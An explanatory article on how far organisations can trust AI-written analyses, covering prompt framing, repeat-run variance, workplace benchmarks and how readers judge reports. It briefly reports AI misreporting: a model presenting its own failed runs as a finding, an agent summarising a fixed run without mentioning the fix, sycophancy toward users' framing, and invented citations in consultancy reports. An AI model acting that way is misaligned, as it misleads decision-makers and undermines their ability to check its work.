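# Trusting AI-generated analysis in organisations: visible prompts, shared prompting and what makes a report checkable

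## How an AI-produced report is made, and what it means to trust one

An AI-produced report is a document whose analysis, and usually most of its wording, comes from an AI model. Such a model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to instructions given in ordinary language. In organisations, these reports include market summaries, budget reviews and memos that set out a decision for the board. One employee describes the task, the model drafts the report within minutes, and colleagues who were not involved act on the result. How far they should rely on it depends on how it was made, and they cannot see most of that process.

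AI use at work is now common, although analysis accounts for a small part of it. In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI in their jobs, for any purpose, at least a few times a week, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running survey of workplace adoption. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 175,000 prompts that people typed into Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, during one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text, and only 1.5% were requests for data analysis. The low share probably understates how often AI output feeds into decisions, because when the researchers sorted whole conversations by the work the user was trying to do, making decisions and solving problems was among the most common categories.

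### From request to decision

Suppose that a building-supplies company runs six depots and that the lease on the northern one ends next summer. The operations manager has to advise the board whether to renew the lease or close the depot and serve its customers from the nearest other site. She has thought for some time that closing is the right course. (The company and its figures are invented.)

She opens the company's AI assistant and types, "The northern depot is underperforming. Using the attached files, write a two-page board memo on whether we should close it when the lease ends." This is a *prompt*, the instructions and questions a person gives an AI model. It is an ordinary prompt, but it favours closure. "Underperforming" is already a conclusion, and closure is the only option she names, although she could also consider a shorter lease or a smaller building. Wording that signals what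 the asker expects or wants to hear is called *framing*. It can affect the memo because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's apparent wishes.

The prompt is only part of the *context*, which is all the material the model works from when it answers. The context also includes files, search results, memory (notes kept from past conversations) and earlier turns of the exchange. The manager attaches last year's depot accounts, the lease and the delivery schedule. She does not attach a letter in which the depot's largest customer insists on next-day delivery, because the sales team has it and she has never seen it. The company's IT department has also written a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a provider or employer adds and that the user and the reader usually never see. It includes an instruction to open with a clear recommendation and keep caveats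 short. The assistant may also fetch material itself. Counts and colleagues describe a Microsoft product that combines language models with an organisation's files, emails and meeting transcripts and with information from the web. In the example, the assistant retrieves an old email in which the finance director called the depot a drain on the group. The manager did not ask for that email and may not know that it influenced the answer.

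The next step is the *run*, in which the model carries out the task once. The model processes the files, executes a short piece of code to add up the accounts, and writes the memo. The *transcript* is the full record, including the prompts, tool use, code, intermediate results and answer. By the memo's estimates, closing the depot saves £1.1 million a year in rent, wages and running costs. But longer lorry journeys cost £0.6 million a year, and customers who go elsewhere take away £0.2 million a year in profit, which leaves a net saving of £0.3 million a year. The closure itself costs £0.9 million, so it pays for itself in three years. The *verdict* is the conclusion drawn from these estimates, which is to close the depot.

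The annual saving depends heavily on an assumption that 10% of the depot's business will leave. The depot's customers bring in £2 million of profit a year, so this assumption produces the £0.2 million loss. The 10% figure doesn't appear in any of the files. If the true figure were 25% and everything else stayed the same, the lost profit would be £0.5 million and the annual saving would be zero.

The manager runs the prompt twice more. Repeated runs of the same prompt can give different answers. One of the new memos also favours closing. The other puts the lost business at 30%, which turns the saving into a loss of £0.1 million a year, and recommends renewing for two years. She keeps the first memo because it seems to her the best argued. This is *selective reporting*, which means trying several analyses and showing only the one with the preferred result. It need not involve dishonesty. An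 answer that agrees with what she already believed will tend to look like better work, and she may dismiss the outlier as a glitch rather than treat it as evidence.

Next she edits the draft. To get the memo down to two pages, she cuts a sentence describing the 10% as an assumption to confirm with the sales team. She also changes "on balance, the figures favour closure" to "we recommend closure". The memo goes out under her name. Its text no longer matches any run's output, so even a reader with the whole transcript would have to compare the two to find the missing sentence.

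Finally the directors, who have little time for the memo, read it and vote. Boards meet periodically and rely heavily on the information management gives them, as Jørgensen notes in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (2026). Some directors may not read the memo itself. Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, says in Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) that boards for now use AI mostly to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes. A summary of the depot memo would come from another run with its own prompt and system prompt, which this time the manager could not see.

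The board receives two pages that look much like any other management paper. The directors can see the estimates and the verdict, but not the word "underperforming" in the prompt, the customer letter that never reached the model, the finance director's email, the memo that favoured renewal or the sentence the manager cut.

### Four things that trust can mean

A director who asks "can we trust this?" may mean any of four questions, and a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

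The simplest question is whether the memo is accurate, and it applies separately to the estimates and the verdict. Every estimate could be right and the verdict still poor, for instance if the company has good reasons to keep a presence in the north that wouldn't appear in any accounts. The verdict could also be right by luck, if two errors in the estimates cancel out.

*Reproducibility* means getting the same result again from the same materials. For the depot memo, the materials would include the prompt, the system prompt, the files, whatever the assistant retrieved, and the same version of the model. Reproducing a result does not show that it is true. If ten further runs all gave 10% of business lost, the board would learn that the model produces this number consistently, but nothing more about the customers. A failure to reproduce is more informative. If the directors had learned that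 one run in three reached the opposite conclusion, they would have had reason to ask what the verdict depended on.

*Verifiability* is how far a reader can establish, with reasonable effort, whether a claim in a report is true. It varies from line to line. A director can check the rent against the lease in a minute, while the lorry costs might take a transport planner an afternoon. To test the 10%, somebody would have to ring the depot's main customers and ask what they would do, which is slow but possible. Verifiability also depends on who is reading, since the finance director can check things that an outside director cannot. A verifiable claim may be false, but somebody can find that out before the vote. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asks Birchall, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" For most lines of the depot memo, a reader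 can check the claim against the lease, the accounts or the customers' answers, with little need to examine the algorithm itself.

Trust in a report also depends on whether a person answers for it, since a model cannot. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," McEnteggart tells Birchall, and no one can vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board with voting rights. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. In the depot case, the manager answers for the memo because she signed it. Her signature gives her a reason to check the figures beforehand and gives the board someone to question afterwards. It does not by itself make the 10% correct, and if she signs without checking, the directors may trust the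 figure more than they should.

Readers should aim for *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a report as much as its actual reliability warrants. A board can trust the memo too much by accepting it because it is well written, or too little by rejecting it, along with its correct calculation of the rent, because a model drafted it. The right level of trust can also differ within a single document. The directors might reasonably accept the rent figure, ask for a second look at the lorry costs, and put off voting until somebody has called the customers. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes, which are high here because a company cannot easily reopen a depot once it has given up the building and let the staff go.

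A remedy therefore helps if it improves the report or brings readers' reliance on it closer to what the report's quality justifies. Simply making readers more trusting does not necessarily help.

### The two proposals

The first remedy is the *visible prompt*, a prompt shown to the readers of the output or to the asker's colleagues. It is meant to correct the imbalance in the depot example, where the person who asked knows far more about the memo's origins than the people who must act on it. Wong argues more generally, in *Workplace AI has a visibility problem. Here’s how to fix it*, that when an employee works through a problem privately with AI and comes back with a polished recommendation, the team never learns which sources the employee consulted, which assumptions the employee tested or what remained uncertain.

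With the prompt attached to the memo, a director could notice the word "underperforming" and ask who had decided that. The sales director could see that the request mentions no alternative to closing. A colleague could run a neutral version of the question, or rerun the original, and compare the results. A manager who knows that the board will see her prompt may also write a fairer one. Attaching the prompt takes little effort, since it already exists and is usually short.

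Wong thinks a reviewer needs only enough context to judge the reasoning and challenge the output. This rarely includes every exploratory prompt, and Wong does not ask for the raw chat. In the depot case, the context would have to include the list of attached files and the discarded runs, neither of which appears in the prompt.

The other remedy is shared prompting, in which several people's prompts shape the analysis. It is meant to reduce bias at the source. The manager chose the wording, the files and the winning answer, and all three choices were biased the same way because one person made them. The sales director fears losing customers, and the depot's supervisor knows that last year's accounts include a one-off repair bill. If they also wrote prompts, their biases should partly offset hers, and they would add facts she lacks. On this view, shared prompting can help even if everyone involved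 is biased, as long as they are biased in different directions.

Shared prompting covers two different arrangements. In *joint prompting*, several people instruct one assistant in the same conversation or document. The sales director reads the draft, objects to the 10% and adds the customer letter, and the model revises the memo with everyone's contributions in its context. People can correct one another and add missing information as they go, but they still produce only one line of work and one answer. If the manager types first, her framing stays in the context for everything that follows, and a junior colleague may not want to contradict her in front of the others.

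In *pooled prompting*, several people prompt separately, and someone then compares or combines their answers. The three colleagues would each write their own request, choose their own files and obtain their own memo. Suppose the memos' estimates of the share of business lost are 10%, 15% and 35%. At the average of 20%, closing saves only £0.1 million a year and takes nine years to pay for itself. The spread may be more useful to the board than the average, because it shows which number the decision depends on. Working separately keeps one person's framing out of the others' answers, but it also means that the supervisor's knowledge of the repair bill improves only the supervisor's memo until somebody compares the three. If everyone uses the same model and the same faulty accounts, their answers will share the same error, and averaging will not remove it.

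### What would count as success

The most direct test of visible prompts would give readers a mix of sound reports and reports with known faults, such as a slanted question, a missing file or a wrong figure. A random half of the readers would also see the prompts. The proposal succeeds if those readers catch more of the faults without raising many more false alarms about the sound reports, and if the extra time they take is acceptable to a real board. They should rely less on the faulty reports and at least as much on the sound ones. If they rely more on both, the prompts have made the reports more persuasive without making readers better at judging them. Readers' liking for visible prompts, or feeling more comfortable with them, could affect whether an organisation can get the practice adopted, but it is not evidence that anyone catches errors. The supposed effect on the person asking needs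 a separate test, which would compare prompts people write for an audience with prompts they write in private, as well as the accuracy of the resulting answers.

A test of shared prompting measures the error in the final report, so it needs questions whose answers the researchers already know. The depot question is a poor candidate because, if the depot closes, nobody will learn what it would have earned by staying open. A group that prompts jointly spends more hours on the task than one person does, so it should have to beat one person who spends the same total time. Similarly, pooled answers from five colleagues should have to beat five runs of a single colleague's prompt. If the five runs do just as well, the gain came from repetition, and the company could have had it without involving the other four.

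## How accurate AI analysis is, and how much it varies from run to run

How closely a board should check a report like the depot memo depends on how often such reports are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain. The most useful evidence comes from tests that give models whole pieces of office work and grade the results as an employer would. By late 2026 the best models met most, but not all, of a professional's requirements on this kind of work. The remaining faults are often hard to see in the finished document.

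### Tests on real office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave each of six leading AI models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task, with no human help.

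Epoch grades the models' output against a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as a failure, because a supervisor would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. They also warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

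In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the two newest models and four others. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor when they analysed a data centre. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. A model's rank on standard tests is therefore a weak guide to the quality of its reports. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month, so such figures go out of date quickly.

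The type of fault matters to a reader as much as the score. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The write-up then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Somebody who read only the write-up would have seen a clear result with a number attached. The equivalent in the depot memo would be code that failed to read two months of invoices, and a paragraph that reported the gap as a fall in the depot's sales.

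The November test showed other weaknesses in the models' research work. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of a model's assessment of its own report.

Results were better when the task was well defined. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This pattern suggests that the board can rely more on how the depot memo adds up the rent and wages than on which assumptions it flags.

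Scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, look much harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's version, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 led and the next-best model tested scored 8.3%. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or 3D modelling, which have little in common with a board memo. The scoring is also all-or-nothing, so work that meets nearly every requirement counts as a failure. If Epoch applied all-or-nothing scoring to its own tasks, using its employee standard, every model in the November test would get zero.

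Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges it close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks large gaps remain, but that they are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (invented facts). Epoch's examples mostly fit that description. This is good news for the accuracy of a report's figures, but it makes faults harder to spot for readers who rely on noticing obvious mistakes.

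### Being right once and being right every time

Simple errors have become rare but have not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models avoid them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, wording or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without search or code.

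The usual way to score such a test is single-try accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter measure, which is the chance that a model gets everything right when it answers all four questions in a family four times each, 16 answers in total. For one question that a model got right in *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is

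c/6 × (c − 1)/5 × (c − 2)/4 × (c − 3)/3.

A model that succeeds five times out of six is 83% accurate on a single try, but this formula puts its chance of four correct answers at one in three. The score for the family is the product of the results for the four questions.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the two measures was wider lower down the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the strict measure.

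The size of the gap also shows that the top five models' mistakes cluster on particular questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, and the top five did far better than that. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Rerunning a prompt can expose only the errors that don't occur every time.

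These percentages are not error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. People also made mistakes. Individual testers working without calculators answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. The weakness with images still matters to anyone who attaches business files, which often contain charts and scanned pages.

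Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, so a correct calculation for one depot gives limited assurance about the same calculation for the next. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, the answer was a near miss, off by one or wrong in a single element, so its size would not have alerted a reader. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. A model could make the same mistake with a lease that has an unusual break clause.

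Accuracy also depends on how much reasoning the model does before answering, which many models let the user choose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest effort setting. Two memos from the same model can therefore differ a great deal in reliability, and readers can't tell from the memos which setting produced them.

### Errors that repeat

The test closest to a full analytical report comes from medicine. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could redo a published study of treatment for an eye disease. They used it as an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as writing code and running it. The data covered 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the researchers compared the model's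 work with the original study's code and results.

The team ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it received the aims of the study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a detailed plan that the investigators had written. The team split the runs equally among three versions of the product, which gave the agent different degrees of independence. Of the 18 runs that involved analysis, 17 produced a result and one failed completely.

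Some of the agent's work was very dependable. Its estimate of the median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years. All nine of its own plans used suitable statistical methods. In nearly every run, the figures in the written results matched the code's output, so the agent rarely made numbers up.

The code sometimes computed the wrong thing. When the agent worked from its own plan, all six runs in the two less independent versions analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the published study's 5,978, because the code left out the eyes that sat exactly on a cut-off. It ran without an error message and made the same mistake every time, so a manager could not have caught it by repeating the analysis.

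With the investigators' more detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes. But the agent's code put the number of injections in the main statistical model, even though the investigators had written in the plan that it should be left out and explained why. In the published analysis, eyes reached good vision at a 43% higher rate for every five extra letters the patient could read on the eye chart at the start. The eight runs' estimates of that effect ranged from 22% to 44%. A reader shown the instructions, which were correct, would have had no reason to suspect that the code departed from them.

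Good plans sometimes led to bad code elsewhere in the study too. Two of the agent's most precise plans led to two of its worst analyses, one of which crashed. The agent then fixed the crash and summarised the corrected run without mentioning the fix.

Clinicians reviewed the 17 narrative summaries and found eight fully satisfactory, seven with minor problems, and two with errors that could mislead a doctor. One of these two claimed that a drug was better at achieving good vision, which the published study had not found. The other reported that patients who started with better eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time, when the opposite was true. The summary called this result paradoxical and confidently explained it, but faulty code had caused the reversal.

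In the original runs, the agent never tested whether the data met the assumptions of the statistical model. When the researchers later told it to run such tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. This is one of the study's more practical findings, because asking for checks takes one sentence in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues used one cleaned dataset and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. They measured correctness by agreement with the published analysis, which had weaknesses too. For example, it did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The exact error rates may not carry over to a budget review, but the type of error probably does, since any analysis of company data needs rules about which records to include.

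### Where identical requests diverge

The opposite problem is an analysis that changes each time somebody runs it. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, studied this with a task a manager might give to a junior analyst. The data were real records of 3,718 public appointments to 43 organisations in New Brunswick, Canada, between 2013 and 2024. The records had the usual defects, including inconsistent names and missing values.

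Cui and Alexander gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same five-step task. Each model had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate each organisation's yearly reappointment rate, test whether the rate went up or down with the number of appointments, and draw a chart. They tried the task as one long prompt and as five separate ones, at four settings of a control called temperature, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

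The models nearly always produced files in the right format. They differed from one another, and from an analysis done by a person, mainly in preparing the data. Cui and Alexander traced the differences to choices that the instructions left open:

- Some code left out whole files or read the years differently.
- Code that sorted the records differently, or broke ties differently, disagreed about which appointment was a person's first. Every later one counts as a reappointment, so the order affects the total.
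- About 1.5% of records named no organisation. Some code kept them as a group of their own and some dropped them, which changed the set of data points in the final test.

Suppose a woman joins a health board in 2014 and returns to the same seat in 2018, but the 2018 record leaves the organisation blank. One program finds no earlier match and counts her as a new appointment, while another drops the record. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Both programs finish normally, and the report would be unlikely to mention either decision.

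The differences affected the result. The test was a regression, which fits a straight line through the data. The line's slope indicates whether organisations that make more appointments reappoint people at a higher or lower rate. The slopes varied in size and even in direction. They also clustered, which suggests that the runs prepared the data in a few distinct ways rather than varying at random.

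How much this matters to a decision depends on whether it changes the conclusion. Analysts usually judge a slope by its *t-statistic*, the slope divided by a measure of its uncertainty, and treat values beyond about two in either direction as evidence of a real relationship. Most runs gave values near zero, as the human analysis did, and would have led to the same conclusion that there was no clear relationship. A few runs from the single long prompt gave values that could have led a reader to conclude that there was one. An employee who ran the analysis only once could have received one of these, with no sign that it was unusual.

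Breaking the task into steps did not clearly help. None of the completed step-by-step runs reached a t-statistic beyond two, but more of the step-by-step runs than the single-prompt runs failed to finish, because a failure at one step stopped the later steps. Google's Gemini Flash 3 finished every attempt with the single prompt but none with the separate prompts, where it looked for a file in the wrong place at step two.

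Human analysts vary in the same way. Cui and Alexander describe a 2018 project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Hiring 29 teams to analyse a depot lease would cost too much, but running a prompt ten times is cheap. Cui and Alexander recommend doing this as standard practice, with models from at least two providers, and reporting the spread of results.

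A few repeat runs may not reveal disagreement. In the depot example, one run in three recommended renewing the lease. If that were the true rate, three runs would all favour closure about 30% of the time, and the manager would see no disagreement. With ten runs, the chance of missing it falls below 2%.

The study covers one task, and its models date from early 2026 or before. The models wrote their code in one attempt, whereas current agents usually run their code, check the output and fix what fails. That should reduce crashes, but it is less likely to settle whether a record with no organisation should count, since either choice produces plausible output. Cui and Alexander also point out that a result that differs from the human analysis is not necessarily wrong.

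### Temperature

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates a score for every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

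pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. At 0.3 it does so about 97% of the time. The formula breaks down at zero, so in practice a temperature of zero means always taking the token with the top score.

A model calculates each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already produced, so an early difference can grow. If one run begins a line of code with "drop" and another begins it with "keep", the rest of the two programs may differ too.

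Cui and Alexander found differences between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should remove all chance, and some were large enough to support different conclusions. One reason is that computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the calculations. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

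In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but only if whoever runs the model has set it up that way.

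Most employees could not use the setting anyway, because workplace assistants seldom display it and some models do not accept it. GPT-5-mini, one of the six models in Cui and Alexander's study, runs only at its default of 1. Other things also change between runs, such as the files an assistant retrieves, the model version, and the wording and framing of the request.

### Paid reports with invented references

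Faulty AI output has also reached clients who paid for expert work. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to a colleague, a professor of constitutional law. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

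Rudge told the Associated Press he found about 20 errors in the report. They included references to nonexistent academic work and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. He alerted journalists, and Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In October the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which included the first disclosure that the team had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

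A similar case emerged in Canada the next month. The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the provincial government, for nearly C$1.6 million, cited at least four research papers that did not exist. A researcher listed as an author on one confirmed that it was not real. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan, and that it stood by the recommendations.

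In both cases outsiders found the errors after publication, although anyone at the firm or the client could have searched for the book in a few minutes. An invented source shows that nobody checked it before signing off the report. That doesn't prove a recommendation is wrong, but it is a reason to doubt the parts of the report that take longer to check. The claim that the recommendations survived intact offers limited reassurance. Other evidence may have supported them, or the references may have had little to do with how the authors reached them.

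Invented references are probably less common with current models, if Mollick is right about where the remaining gaps lie. Readers should still check that cited works exist, which is quick. But that check would not have found the 184 missing eyes or the wrongly included injection count in Wu and colleagues' study. Finding those errors required reading the code and comparing its results with an analysis already known to be sound. A company commissioning a new report seldom has such an analysis.

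## How managers and colleagues judge AI-produced reports

The directors who receive the depot memo will judge it without reading its code or repeating its analysis. They will rely mainly on what they can see: its length, how well it is written, how certain it sounds, the sources it cites, the name at the bottom and any mention of AI. Readers treat these features, called cues, as signs of quality. A cue is useful only if reports that have it tend to be more accurate than reports that lack it, and most of the cues researchers have tested are weak guides to accuracy.

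### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones with little more than its explanation to go on. They gave 301 US adults, recruited online, 40 questions each, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

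The researchers scored these estimates for calibration and for discrimination. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the estimates into groups by level of confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where group *m* holds nₘ of the N estimates. Suppose readers give 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confidence to another 50, of which half are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

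Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A director could be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. If 80% of a memo's claims are true and she is 80% confident in every one, her calibration error is zero, but her estimates don't help her choose which claims to check.

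With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.6 on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the models contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations didn't convey it. Participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to a more accurate assistant could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the participants' poor discrimination.

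In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of its wording. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but they were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A paragraph justifying the depot memo's 10% would therefore probably make the directors more comfortable with the figure, even if it contained no evidence about the customers.

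People also gave much lower estimates when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". This is sensible if the wording reflects real uncertainty, but the manager in the depot example had edited out the memo's doubts. Her changes would probably raise the directors' confidence, although the evidence stayed the same.

That study used old models and participants who were not specialists, but a recent experiment had a similar result. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who saw no explanation averaged 5.86 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. Explanations of the system's uncertainty did not widen this gap, with averages of 5.80 and 5.76. Confidence also rose slightly when the AI system's stated certainty was high.

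### Polished writing

Clear, well-organised prose used to take time, so it was modest evidence that the author had taken care. A model can now produce it in seconds, whether or not the analysis is good.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. Each paper had three summaries: the authors' original, a version of it edited by a small AI model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell which was which, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited summaries highest for clarity and trustworthiness and the wholly AI-written ones lowest. The statements they rated included "Based on the abstract, I trust the research." The research was the same in every case, so the difference in trust came from the writing.

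Polish does not always make a text seem more trustworthy. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 LinkedIn users a mix of real posts and versions refined by AI. On average, the refinement made no detectable difference to how trustworthy the posts seemed, and readers identified AI involvement correctly 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The instructions given to the model mattered more. The prompt that changed ratings most told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers considered these posts more trustworthy, although the model had made up the addition and nobody had verified it. The prompt also asked for a more engaging and exciting post, so the tone may have contributed as much as the idea.

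### Citations

References tell readers where to check a report, but in practice many readers are reassured by seeing them and don't check. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to look up information and make plans. The participants found answers more trustworthy when they had citations, but felt no need to open the links. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources the assistant had used, which can expose a misquotation but not an error in the source. An earlier experiment, reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), also found that people felt more confident in their answers when the AI's responses came with sources.

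The number of citations is a poor guide to whether the text is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of chatbots that answer questions about the news, found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not track its accuracy. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of long AI-written reports on Chinese law, found that reports that backed their claims with more legal authority tended to have less reliable citations. A model that searches more widely finds more statutes and cases, which gives it more chances to describe one wrongly or attach it to a claim it doesn't support.

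In the legal test, removing citations to authorities that did not exist raised the reliability score from 0.74 to 0.81. A fuller revision, which addressed more than whether the authorities existed, raised it to 0.89. Checking that cited works exist therefore finds only some of the faults.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people judging AI answers: the source document, passages selected from it, and an explanation by a language model. People given the explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They did not report trusting their aid more than others trusted theirs, but they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Reliance rose further when the answer combined several pieces of information in a list or summary, as most of a board memo does, perhaps because such answers take more effort to check.

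### When managers know that AI helped

A reader who knows that AI helped to write a report might examine it more closely or might mark it down. A French team tested this in June 2023 with managers at a large consulting firm. Two master's students, hired as junior analysts, wrote four research briefs for invented clients without AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT, using 138 prompts in total. Every manager rated both versions of two briefs. The managers sat in two classrooms. The researchers told only one classroom which version AI had helped with, and did not show those managers the prompts.

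Yang, Allen and colleagues reported the first results in *GPT in the Loop*. Of the 45 managers who signed up, 27 finished, of whom 16 knew the source and 11 did not. Managers who did not know the source could not tell the versions apart, and believed that the analysts had used ChatGPT 77% of the time for both. Those who knew the source rated the briefs more favourably and would have put about 13 percentage points more of the content into a client pitch. The average across all managers was 56%.

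The increase was about the same for the briefs written without AI, so the managers were evidently not rewarding the use of ChatGPT. They may have liked knowing how each document was produced. Everyone in a room received the same treatment, so some other difference between the two rooms may instead explain the increase. With 27 people, chance differences between the groups could be large, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

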